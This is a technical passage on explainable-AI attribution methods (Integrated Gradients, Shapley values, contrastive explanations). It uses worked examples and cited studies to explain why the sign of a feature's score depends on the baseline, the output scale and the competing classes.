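| LIME with the weights above | 2/3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Occlusion | all | −2 | −3 | −5 |

The score of x1 turns negative once the fraction exceeds one third. The rows disagree even though none contains an arithmetic mistake, which Sarpong and Commey call "disagreement without error". Disagreement is also common in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

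The methods agree that x2 did not raise the output, because the slope for x2 is 0 or −3 everywhere. With any number of features, if a feature's value is above the baseline and raising it never lowers the output anywhere between the baseline and the input, then occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline all give it a score of zero or more. These three methods can give a feature opposite signs only if its effect changes direction somewhere in that range, as the effect of x1 does.

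### How far the axioms settle the choice

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients with axioms. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, Sensitivity requires that feature to have a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this axiom when the output has levelled off. LIME can also fail it, because its altered copies may all lie where the output is flat. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however their units are arranged.

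DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. In one of the paper's examples, two networks compute the same function in different ways:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions for the upper network, but 2 and −1 for the lower one.

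The paper also argues that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among methods that add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. All such path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients uses a straight line, the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But the Shapley value also meets all these conditions, because it averages over many paths, each of which changes one feature at a time.

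*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the difference with a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For the inputs 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because the output equals that input all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

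*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows which extra axioms would decide between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single baseline. Both methods satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a rule that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. Integrated Gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value with a single baseline is the only method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature's value never lowers its score if the output never falls as that feature rises.

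For the cube of x1 + x2 at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional answer a little more principled. But someone explaining a prediction may have no view about proportionality, and the theorem then gives them no reason to prefer either method. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, which are also the assumptions of an impossibility theorem, discussed later, about inferring a model's behaviour from its attributions.

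### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can change the sign of a feature's score, even with the same method. For the small network at (2, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (3, 0) leaves the baseline output at 6 − 6 = 0, so the scores must still add up to −2. Both units are active along the whole line from (3, 0) to (2, 1), where the output has a slope of −1 for x1 and −3 for x2. Along this line x1 falls by 1 and x2 rises by 1, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of (−1) · (−1) = +1 and x2 a score of −3.

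The Shapley value of x1 is also +1, because lowering x1 from 3 to 2 raises the output by 1 whether x2 is 0 or 1. Occlusion also gives +1. The network is linear over the range between this baseline and the input, so there is no interaction effect to divide between x1 and x2.

| Score of x1 at (2, 1) | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | +1 |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | +1 |
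| Occlusion | −2 | +1 |

Both columns are correct. One compares x1 = 2 with x1 = 0, and the other compares it with x1 = 3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but that doesn't rule out either of these, since both have an output of exactly zero.

The same paper also recommends a baseline with no signal in it. An image can contain a signal even if the network's output for it is near zero. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would reflect its peculiarities. The usual choice is a black image. Random noise also contains no objects, but Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because the resulting attributions show edges more cleanly. Other options are a blurred copy of the input image or the average of the training images,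 which is a uniform grey for the ImageNet collection.

The sign of a score in a heatmap therefore depends on the baseline colour. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline, to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the edges. The negative scores mean that brightening the interiors lowered the output on average along the path from black to their real colour. Because the comparison was with black, these scores do not show that healthy tissue in the same place would have led to a higher grade.

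In a table of data, zero is rarely a neutral value. The meaning of a zero temperature depends on the scale, and an age of zero describes a newborn. A common alternative baseline is the average of each column, but the combined averages may not resemble any real case. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the person who will use the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, they would set age and other unchangeable features to the applicant's own values. These features then score zero, even if the model uses them, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

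A text network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the usual baseline is a list of zeros. No word has this embedding, so the network could never receive the baseline as real text. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so a word with no importance at all would have an embedding of zeros. For their translation network, they set every token's embedding to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

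Deleting words, as LIME and SHAP often do with text, creates a related problem. In a 2022 workshop paper, Frossard, Detyniecki and colleagues point out that the remaining fragments are unlike anything that classifiers built on the language model BERT saw in training. The score then partly measures how the network reacts to broken text. The same problem arises with images when a method mixes real pixels with black ones. Integrated Gradients instead uses dimmed copies of the whole picture, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less unrealistic than such mixtures.

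When no single baseline is convincing, a method can average over many. Expected Gradients does this for Integrated Gradients by drawing its baselines from the training data. However, the average can hide differences between the scores from individual baselines. For the small network, averaging x1's Shapley values for the baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) gives +0.25, which is not its score under either baseline.

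### Why one model has several Shapley values

Shapley's theorem singles out one set of scores for each function v, but v has to come from somewhere. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways to define the output when only the features in S are present:

- Single baseline: give the absent features their values in one chosen baseline.
- Random baseline: draw a whole baseline from the data, fill in the absent features from it, and average the outputs over many draws.
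- Conditional: average the output over the cases in the data that match the explained input on the features in S.

This can change the sign of a feature's score, as a small dataset shows. Suppose that half the cases are (3, 0) and half are (2, 1), so the small network's average output is −1. At (2, 1) the output is −2, so the scores must add up to −1. With random baselines, x1 gets +1 when the draw is (3, 0) and 0 when it is (2, 1), an average of +0.5, and x2 gets −1.5. In the conditional version, learning either value lowers the expected output from −1 to −2, because an x1 of 2 always occurs with an x2 of 1. Learning the other value then changes nothing, so both features get −0.5.

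So x1 has a positive Shapley value in one version and a negative one in the other, for the same network, input and data. Only the version that accounts for correlations attributes to x1 the effect of the information it carries about x2, as with the two versions of SHAP that Chen and colleagues compared.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version breaks several of the axioms if one applies them to the model instead of to v. Their simplest example involving signs is the function 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs (x, y), which are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet y scores about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so a low y is associated with a high output.

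They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The conditional version gave nonzero scores even to the seven features with a weight of zero, much as it did to body mass index in the health survey. Rare values cause another problem. If no other patient has exactly the same value on any feature, the first feature in each order identifies the patient and is assigned the entire change, so all ten features get the same score regardless of the model. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

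If the features are independent, the random-baseline and conditional versions give the same results. Otherwise, a reader needs to know which one the software used. KernelSHAP normally fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, while TreeSHAP, which is designed for decision trees, offers both options. Researchers disagree about which version suits causal questions.

### A 2026 variant of Integrated Gradients and its signed version

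Slopes in deep networks vary erratically, and averaging along a line removes only part of the noise. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method (ERIG) that uses slopes only to decide how to divide each change in output. At every small step along the line, each feature gets a share of the change:

share of feature i = exp(slopei² / τ) / Σ exp(slopej² / τ)

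The feature's score is the sum, over all steps, of its share times the change in output. The shares come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one, and the scores satisfy completeness. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads each change across the features.

Squaring removes the sign of the slope, so a feature's score gets its sign from whether the output was rising or falling while the feature had a large share. In the small network, on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output first rises by 4/3 while only x1 has a slope, then falls by 10/3 while x2 has the steeper slope. With τ = 3, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, x1 scores +0.84 and x2 scores −2.84. Integrated Gradients gives them 0 and −2.

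ERIG's formula gives a share of every change even to a feature that the network never uses, because that feature's slope is zero and exp(0) is 1. ERIG therefore violates the dummy axiom, and a small positive score may belong to an irrelevant feature rather than one that pushes the prediction up.

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on eleven image networks. In tests that remove or reveal pixels in order of their scores, it performed about as well as the best existing method. Its scores matched object outlines about 24% better than the next-best method's and were, on average, about 47 times more stable when the image changed slightly. Part of the stability gain comes from the size of the scores. A stability measure that corrects for size improved only from 7.1 to 4.9 for one network, ViT-Base.

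Myana and colleagues also test a signed version, which multiplies each share by the sign of the slope. This raised the overlap between the scores and the objects from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but the signed version did worse on every test of pixel removal and stability. They explain that slopes on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while slopes in the background alternate and cancel. The signed map therefore shows where the network responds consistently, while the unsigned map shows where it responds strongly. They keep the unsigned version as the default.

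The name "signed" is misleading when the output falls along the path. In the small network, the signed version gives x2 a score of +3.12, although raising x2 never raises the output. The score is positive because the slope for x2 is negative while the output is falling, and the two minus signs cancel. The score has the same sign as the slope only where the output rises along the path, as the predicted class's output usually does when the path runs from a black image to the actual one.

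### Grouping features that interact

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) scores each group of features, such as a patch of pixels, as a unit instead of proposing another way to divide interactions. It proves that interactions between groups cause explanation methods to disagree. The same interactions cause disagreement among faithfulness metrics, which researchers use to decide which method is best. Without interactions between groups, a single explanation is optimal on all of those metrics.

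The remedy is to put features that interact strongly into the same group. Papernotes' summary of the paper describes a procedure that starts with single features or small patches. For each group, it compares the effect of adding the group alone with the effect of removing it from the complete input. It takes the group with the largest gap and merges it with the group it interacts with most. Merging stops when the gaps are small enough or there are few enough groups. For images, only neighbouring patches can merge. In tests on three image networks, these groups produced less disagreement than a fixed grid with patches of the same average size.

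In the small network at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x1 scores +1 when added alone and −2 when removed, a gap of 3. The gap for x2 is also 3, so the procedure would merge them into one group. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give this group a score of −2, but that score doesn't show whether x1 raised or lowered the output. Grouping works well for features that belong together anyway, like the pixels of one eye. It is less useful to a patient who wants to know whether blood pressure raised a predicted risk if the group also contains age and weight.

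Another approach keeps the features separate and divides the inputs into regions. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to interactions and to the handling of dependent features, the second of which caused the conflicting Shapley values above. Its method looks for regions where both problems are small. In one example with 2,000 samples, a single split at x3 = 0 removed all interactions among more than two features. The small network shows why this can work. With the baseline (3, 0), everything between the baseline and the input lay in one linear region, so all the methods gave x1 a score of +1. This positive direction applies only to comparisons within that region.

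A network can also learn to avoid most interactions between groups. *AtomEx* (2026) describes an image model whose decisions depend on up to ten groups of image regions, and reports that a simple sum over the groups accounts for 99.97% of the variation in the class's logit when groups are switched on and off in every combination. Each group's Shapley value has the same sign as its coefficient in the sum, so the sign of the attribution for these groups can be read almost like the sign of a weight in a linear model.

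## How the chosen output can reverse a feature's sign

Each score in the previous two sections explains one number, but a classifier computes a logit and a probability for every class. A feature can score positively for one of these outputs and negatively for another, even with the same method, input and baseline.

### From a logit to a probability

Suppose that a network has two classes, A and B, and that both logits are 0 when a certain feature is absent. Each class then has a probability of 0.50. The feature adds 0.5 to A's logit and 2 to B's, so A's probability becomes

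e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39) = 0.18

The feature raised A's logit but lowered A's probability from 0.50 to 0.18, because it raised B's logit more.

For small changes, an exact rule follows from the definition of softmax. The logarithm of A's probability is A's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total:

log pA = zA − log(e^zA + e^zB + …)

When the feature changes slightly, each term e^zk in the total changes at a rate of e^zk times the slope of zk. Dividing by the total turns e^zk into the probability pk, so

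slope of log pA = slope of zA − (pA · slope of zA + pB · slope of zB + …)

The part in brackets is the average slope of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. Increasing a feature therefore raises a class's probability only if the slope of that class's logit is above this average. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which extends Grad-CAM, gives the same formula multiplied by pA. That product is the slope of pA itself, and it has the same sign because pA is positive. In the example, if both logits rise steadily as the feature goes from 0 to 1, the slope of log pA starts at 0.5 − (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 2) = −0.75.

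The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a second network subtracts the feature's value from both logits, the feature lowers A's logit by 0.5 and raises B's by 1. The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, but the feature's score for A's logit is positive in the first and negative in the second. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks. The sign of a score for a single logit can therefore depend on which network training happens to produce.

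With three or more classes, the sign for a probability can also change from one input to another, even if every logit is a plain linear formula. Suppose the feature adds 0.5 to A's logit, 2 to B's and nothing to C's:

| Probabilities of A, B and C without the feature | Probability of A with the feature |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.50, 0.02, 0.48 | 0.57 |

The feature lowers A's probability when B has a substantial probability and raises it when B's probability is small. In a linear model with one output, increasing a feature that has a positive weight always raises the output, but in a linear classifier with several classes, increasing a feature that has a positive weight for one class can lower that class's probability.

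### Weak positive contributors

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, state the general condition for this reversal. They define a weak positive contributor to class A as a feature that raises A's logit but satisfies

1 < e^gA < average of e^gk over the other classes

Here gk is the amount the feature adds to the logit of class k. The average covers every class except A, and each class's weight is its share of their total probability without the feature. The theorem is that such a feature always lowers A's probability. This is because adding the feature multiplies each class's term in the softmax total by e^gk, and A's share of the total falls if A's multiplier is smaller than the average multiplier of the other classes.

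In both rows of the table, A's multiplier is e^0.5 = 1.65. In the first row, B has 20% of the probability outside A, so the competitors' average multiplier is 0.2 · 7.39 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.28. This is higher than A's multiplier, so A's probability falls. In the second row, B has 4% of the probability outside A, so the average is 1.26, which is lower than A's multiplier, and A's probability rises.

The first row also shows that the initial slope can have the opposite sign to the effect of a larger change. Before the feature has any effect, the slope of log pA is 0.5 − (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 2 + 0.4 · 0) = +0.05, so a small increase in the feature raises A's probability. As the feature grows, B's probability rises and B's steep slope gets more weight in the average, so A's probability eventually falls below its starting value.

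The theorem's proof compares the complete input with the same input minus one feature, as occlusion does, although Cai and colleagues describe the theorem as independent of any attribution method. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients combine several comparisons, and their signs can change under other conditions, as an example below shows.

The theorem helps explain why some heatmaps give negative scores to parts of an object that the network has correctly recognised. Cai and colleagues show examples from Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits. In an image of a 7, the negative pixels form a 1, and in an image of a 9 they form a 4. These strokes belong to the digit in the picture, but they are also evidence for a competing class. Removing features in order of their signed scores leaves such strokes in place, which distorts some tests that retrain the network on what remains. Pixels on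 the object can also get negative scores simply because they lower the logit of the correct class. Computing the score for both the logit and the probability distinguishes the two cases.

### Subtracting the competitors' scores

The slope formula has another form, which separates the class from its competitors:

slope of log pA = (1 − pA) · (slope of zA − average slope of the other logits)

The average uses the same weights as the theorem. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, observe that features important for one class may also be important for others. Their weighted contrast is the second factor in this formula, and they apply the same subtraction to other scores, including Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. The factor 1 − pA is the same for every feature and never negative, so leaving it out doesn't change the signs, but does keep all the scores from shrinking towards zero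 when the network is almost certain of its answer.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments. In one, using nine networks, they changed each pixel of ImageNet pictures by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of the pixel's score. Following the slopes of the logit raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, so each set of signs was right about the output it described.

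In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used a network that identifies bird species and chose images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Counting only the top two species, the runner-up had an average probability of 0.29. Blurring everything except the regions with positive Grad-CAM scores for the runner-up raised its probability to 0.46 with scores for the logit and to 0.76 with scores for the weighted contrast. The logit heatmaps for the two species looked much alike, whereas the contrastive ones were nearly complementary, with red areas in one where the other had blue. A likely reason is that many regions raise the logits of both species and so do little to distinguish them.

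### Reversals with only two classes

In a two-class classifier with a single logit, the probability rises whenever the logit rises, so a slope or an occlusion score has the same sign on both scales. A Shapley value can have different signs on the two scales, because it averages several changes in output, and converting logits to probabilities shrinks some of those changes far more than others.

Suppose a network has two features and gives these outputs:

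| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Both | 5 | 0.993 |

Adding the first feature raises the logit by 2 if the second is absent and lowers it by 3 if the second is present, so its Shapley value for the logit is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. On the probability scale, the same two changes are +0.381 and −0.006, so its Shapley value is positive, at about +0.19.

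The better scale depends on what matters to the user. The drop in log-odds from 8 to 5 hardly changes the probability, but it raises the odds of the other class from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 150. A user who wants to know why the probability is far above one half can ignore that drop, but it matters to someone running a screening test where rare misses are harmful.

Integrated Gradients has the same weakness. In the running example, x1 scored exactly 0 at (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). If we treat the network's output as a logit and apply the method to the probability instead, x1 scores about +0.02.

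### Why this token and not that one

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. The features are the tokens of the prompt and those the model has already written.

The choice of output matters even more when there are so many competing outputs. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb is "barking".

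Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between two outputs, the token the model predicted (the target) and an alternative (the foil):

contrastive output = logit of target − logit of foil

The word "dog" gets a high score when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking". Evidence that supports both verbs equally, such as the need for "-ing", cancels out. So does any amount that a feature adds to every logit, which removes the ambiguity described earlier. The difference between the target's and foil's logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the foil's.

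A positive contrastive score shows only that a feature raises the target's logit relative to the chosen foil's. In the first row of the three-class table, the feature adds 0.5 to A's logit, 2 to B's and 0 to C's. Its score for A is +0.5 with C as the foil and −1.5 with B. A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.42 even though the score against C is positive.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations identify the right evidence, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally matched the relevant words better than ordinary scores did, and the advantage was larger when those words were further from the prediction.

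The benefit for human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students saw sentences with two candidate words and guessed which one GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2's own prediction was wrong, students given contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

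### From embedding dimensions to red and blue words

A token's embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a method first computes a score for each number. Gradient times input then adds them up:

score of a token = Σ (value in dimension k · slope for dimension k)

Suppose an embedding has three dimensions with the values 0.5, −1 and 2, and the slopes are 2, 1 and −0.2. The products are 1, −1 and −0.4, which add up to a token score of −0.4. A total can be small because large positive and negative products cancel. Another common score adds up the absolute values of the slopes, which here gives 3.2. It measures how sensitive the output is to the token, but it can never be negative and so contains no information about direction, which is partly why Yin and Neubig left it out of their study with the students.

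Heatmaps of text usually colour tokens with positive scores red and those with negative scores blue. In a contrastive heatmap, red tokens favour the target and blue tokens favour the foil, so swapping the target and foil reverses every colour. If the target is a mistake, the red tokens are the ones that supported it.

### Explaining mistakes by Qwen3 and Olmo

Most early work on language models used short, artificial prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the contrastive approach to 926 failures on four standard benchmarks, which cover following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks with software tools. The failures came from two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The paper used AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, as its attribution method.

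For each failure, the researchers looked for the first token that made the answer go wrong. Four large language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two models agreed on. The foil had to lead to a correct answer when it replaced the wrong token. Tan and colleagues also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 above the foil's, which makes the wrong token more than 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

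Only 41% of failures in mathematics and 17% to 21% on the other benchmarks met these conditions. For instructions and software tools, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they found no suitable foil. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that depend on a single token, not to those that build up over many steps. The number of usable cases is also unclear. The percentages imply about 145 for instructions, mathematics and coding together, but the paper's appendix gives 57.

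One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative score, as evidence against writing a comma, but it did so only in the 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues found that too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In other cases an irrelevant token had too much weight, for example when a model copied "(a" from earlier code instead of writing "(min".

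For instructions, coding and software tools, the heatmap alone showed a recognisable cause in most cases. In mathematics, many mistakes remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers with attribution graphs. For instance, the 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the digit 0 instead of 1 after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4". Scores for the words in the prompt give little information about how a network calculates a power.

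Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the smallest one's instruction failures, and the scores of the instruction words went from zero or above to clearly negative. Part of this shift was inevitable, because the scores add up roughly to the difference between the logits and so must become more negative overall when a model switches from the wrong token to the right one. The shift is still informative because it shows that the instruction words contributed to the change.

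Researchers made a similar comparison across the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think. They chose instructions that the model failed to follow after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and examined the same cases at later stages. The preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily, with the largest change in the scores between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Some decline is likely whenever researchers select cases because an early version of the model got them wrong.

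A masking test gives more direct evidence that the red tokens supported the mistakes. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This required masking an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The test doesn't show whether the blue tokens favoured the foil.

Interpreting the heatmaps also took judgement. Two annotators agreed on the type of mistake in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. Agreement on the coding cases rose to 83% after the discussion. The choice of foil had a limited effect. When 12 failures were tested with other plausible foils, about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same on average.

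### Whether other recent methods keep the sign

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the sign but explains only a single logit. It starts from the list of weights that produces the target token's logit, propagates this list back through the network once, and multiplies the result by each prompt token's embedding. A positive score means that the token raised the target's logit. Jantsch and colleagues avoid probabilities because the slope of a probability almost vanishes when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. They acknowledge that the method therefore misses anything that helps the target only by lowering its competitors' logits.

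Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A test of the method on 1,024 heads in a Llama model compared each head's score with the effect of overwriting that head's output. The signs agreed for every head with a substantial effect, but about 900 heads had almost no effect. The test did not cover the scores of prompt tokens.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the probability of a whole response:

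score of a token = log [ P(response, given the prompt) / P(response, given the prompt with this token unknown) ]

To compute the lower probability, the method tries every token in the vocabulary in that position and weights each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The baseline is an average over plausible replacements rather than an artificial embedding of zeros. A negative score means that the response would be more likely with an average replacement than with the actual token. Because the method uses probabilities, it accounts for the competitors' logits.

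In one prompt, a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters received a text labelled "Passage" and a question about it. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and "entence" was a more likely token in its place. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", a muddled answer became coherent. This shows that the label mattered but doesn't confirm the sign, because a negative score means that the change should make the original, muddled answer more likely. The method also requires a lot of computation, and the evidence so far comes from seven prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

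Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, discard the sign by design:

score of a token = attention gate · (β · curvature + γ · effect of masking)

The gate measures how much information flows from the token to the prediction. The curvature term measures, in absolute value, how fast the slopes change with the token's embedding. The last term measures how far masking the token shifts the next-token probabilities, in any direction. None of these terms can be negative, and neither can the weights β and γ.

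In a test that combined an irrelevant story with a passage containing the answer to a question, HETA concentrated its scores on the passage more than nine other methods did. Its results of 4.25 to 5.10 are hard to interpret, however, because the test's definition allows a maximum of 1 when scores are never negative. Pramanik and colleagues use "directional" to mean that information flows from earlier tokens to the predicted one. For the itinerary without commas, HETA could give the word "commas" a high score whether the word made the model less likely or more likely to write a comma.

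## What a positive or negative attribution says about the model's behaviour

Many readers take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. A test in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) invites this kind of interpretation. A language model, acting as a reader with limited background in machine learning, receives the SHAP values for a prediction and a proposed change to some features. It must predict whether the output will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same. Its instructions are to look up each changed feature's SHAP value, note the direction of the change, consider how the contribution might change and estimate the net effect.

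For the small network f(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) − 3 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), x1 has a Shapley value of +0.5 at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). This is the average of its effect when added first, +2, and its effect when added second, −1. Someone who sees this positive score would probably expect the output to rise if x1 increases to 1.1, but it falls from −1 to −1.1.

The interaction with x2 causes this particular error. But even without interactions, when a feature is above its baseline, its score comes from comparing its value with lower ones, and that comparison doesn't cover the values the feature would take if it were raised.

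The range of the comparison also affects averaged slopes. At (0.5, 0.6), the slope for x1 in the small network is −1. The average slope over all values of x2 within 0.1 of the input is still −1, but it is 0 over values within 0.3 and +0.2 over values within 0.5. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the sign of a gradient-based score can depend on how strongly the method perturbs the input. It concludes that a negative sign doesn't necessarily reflect a negative contribution, and that squared slopes, which have no sign, are preferable unless a method has a specific use for the sign.

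### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, a user wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower a model's output. The user has the attributions but not the model, and can use any rule, including a randomised one, to infer the answer from the scores.

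Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule predicts a rise when the output rises, and specificity is the probability that it predicts a fall when the output falls. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

A person could also ignore the attributions and toss a biased coin that gives "rises" with probability p. This has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem is that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, no rule can beat the coin:

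specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem therefore covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

The proof needs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. Such models are easy to build. Here are three small networks with a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
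| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.2 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Completeness alone fixes the score at +1 in all three networks, because the whole change in output must be assigned to the only feature. Suppose a rule returns "rises" with probability p when the score is +1. That probability is the same for the first network, where "rises" is right, and the third, where it is wrong. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the bound. Knowing the prediction as well doesn't help, since all three networks output 1.

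With more features, the construction gives each feature its own function and adds them up. In such an additive model, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each feature by the change in its function from the baseline to the input. One function can therefore change shape without affecting the other features' scores. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the competing versions of that function must also have the same average over the set, and bending the function at points away from the input can achieve this.

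The construction therefore requires a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the input and farther away, and a baseline that includes values outside the input's immediate neighbourhood. Linear models are not flexible enough, because a line that falls near the input falls everywhere. Neural networks easily are, as the table shows with at most two hidden units.

Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the result to other common uses of attribution. One is finding spurious features, which means checking whether the model reacts to a feature it should ignore. The first two networks in the table have the same score, but only the first reacts to a small change. Another use is algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they lack completeness, and a gradient does give the slope, which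 is what a question about very small changes asks for.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

An obvious objection is that the theorem concerns worst cases. A rich class of models contains one for which the reader's rule fails, but training may never produce that model. The theorem alone can't resolve this objection, because its definitions of sensitivity and specificity don't account for how likely a model is.

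Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result, which uses a very simple family of models:

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

The input is x = 1, and a is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and a baseline distribution with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, such as all values between −1.5 and 1.5 with equal probability. The average output over the baseline is then 0.75a, so the score and the slope are

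score = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

slope = 2a − 1

The slope is positive when a is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when a is above 4, so the two have opposite signs between these values. At a = 1, the slope is +1 and the score is −0.75. A draw from a standard normal distribution falls between 0.5 and 4 about 31% of the time.

Using the sign of the score to predict the slope's direction is right 69% of the time, which is no better than always answering "falls" without looking at the score. The slope is negative in 69% of these models, and the score is negative for practically all of them, so its sign adds almost nothing.

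The score and the slope differ in sign more often when the power is higher. With n = 4 and baseline values between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is −0.0125a − 1, which is close to −1 for any likely value of a, while the slope is 4a − 1, so their signs differ about 40% of the time.

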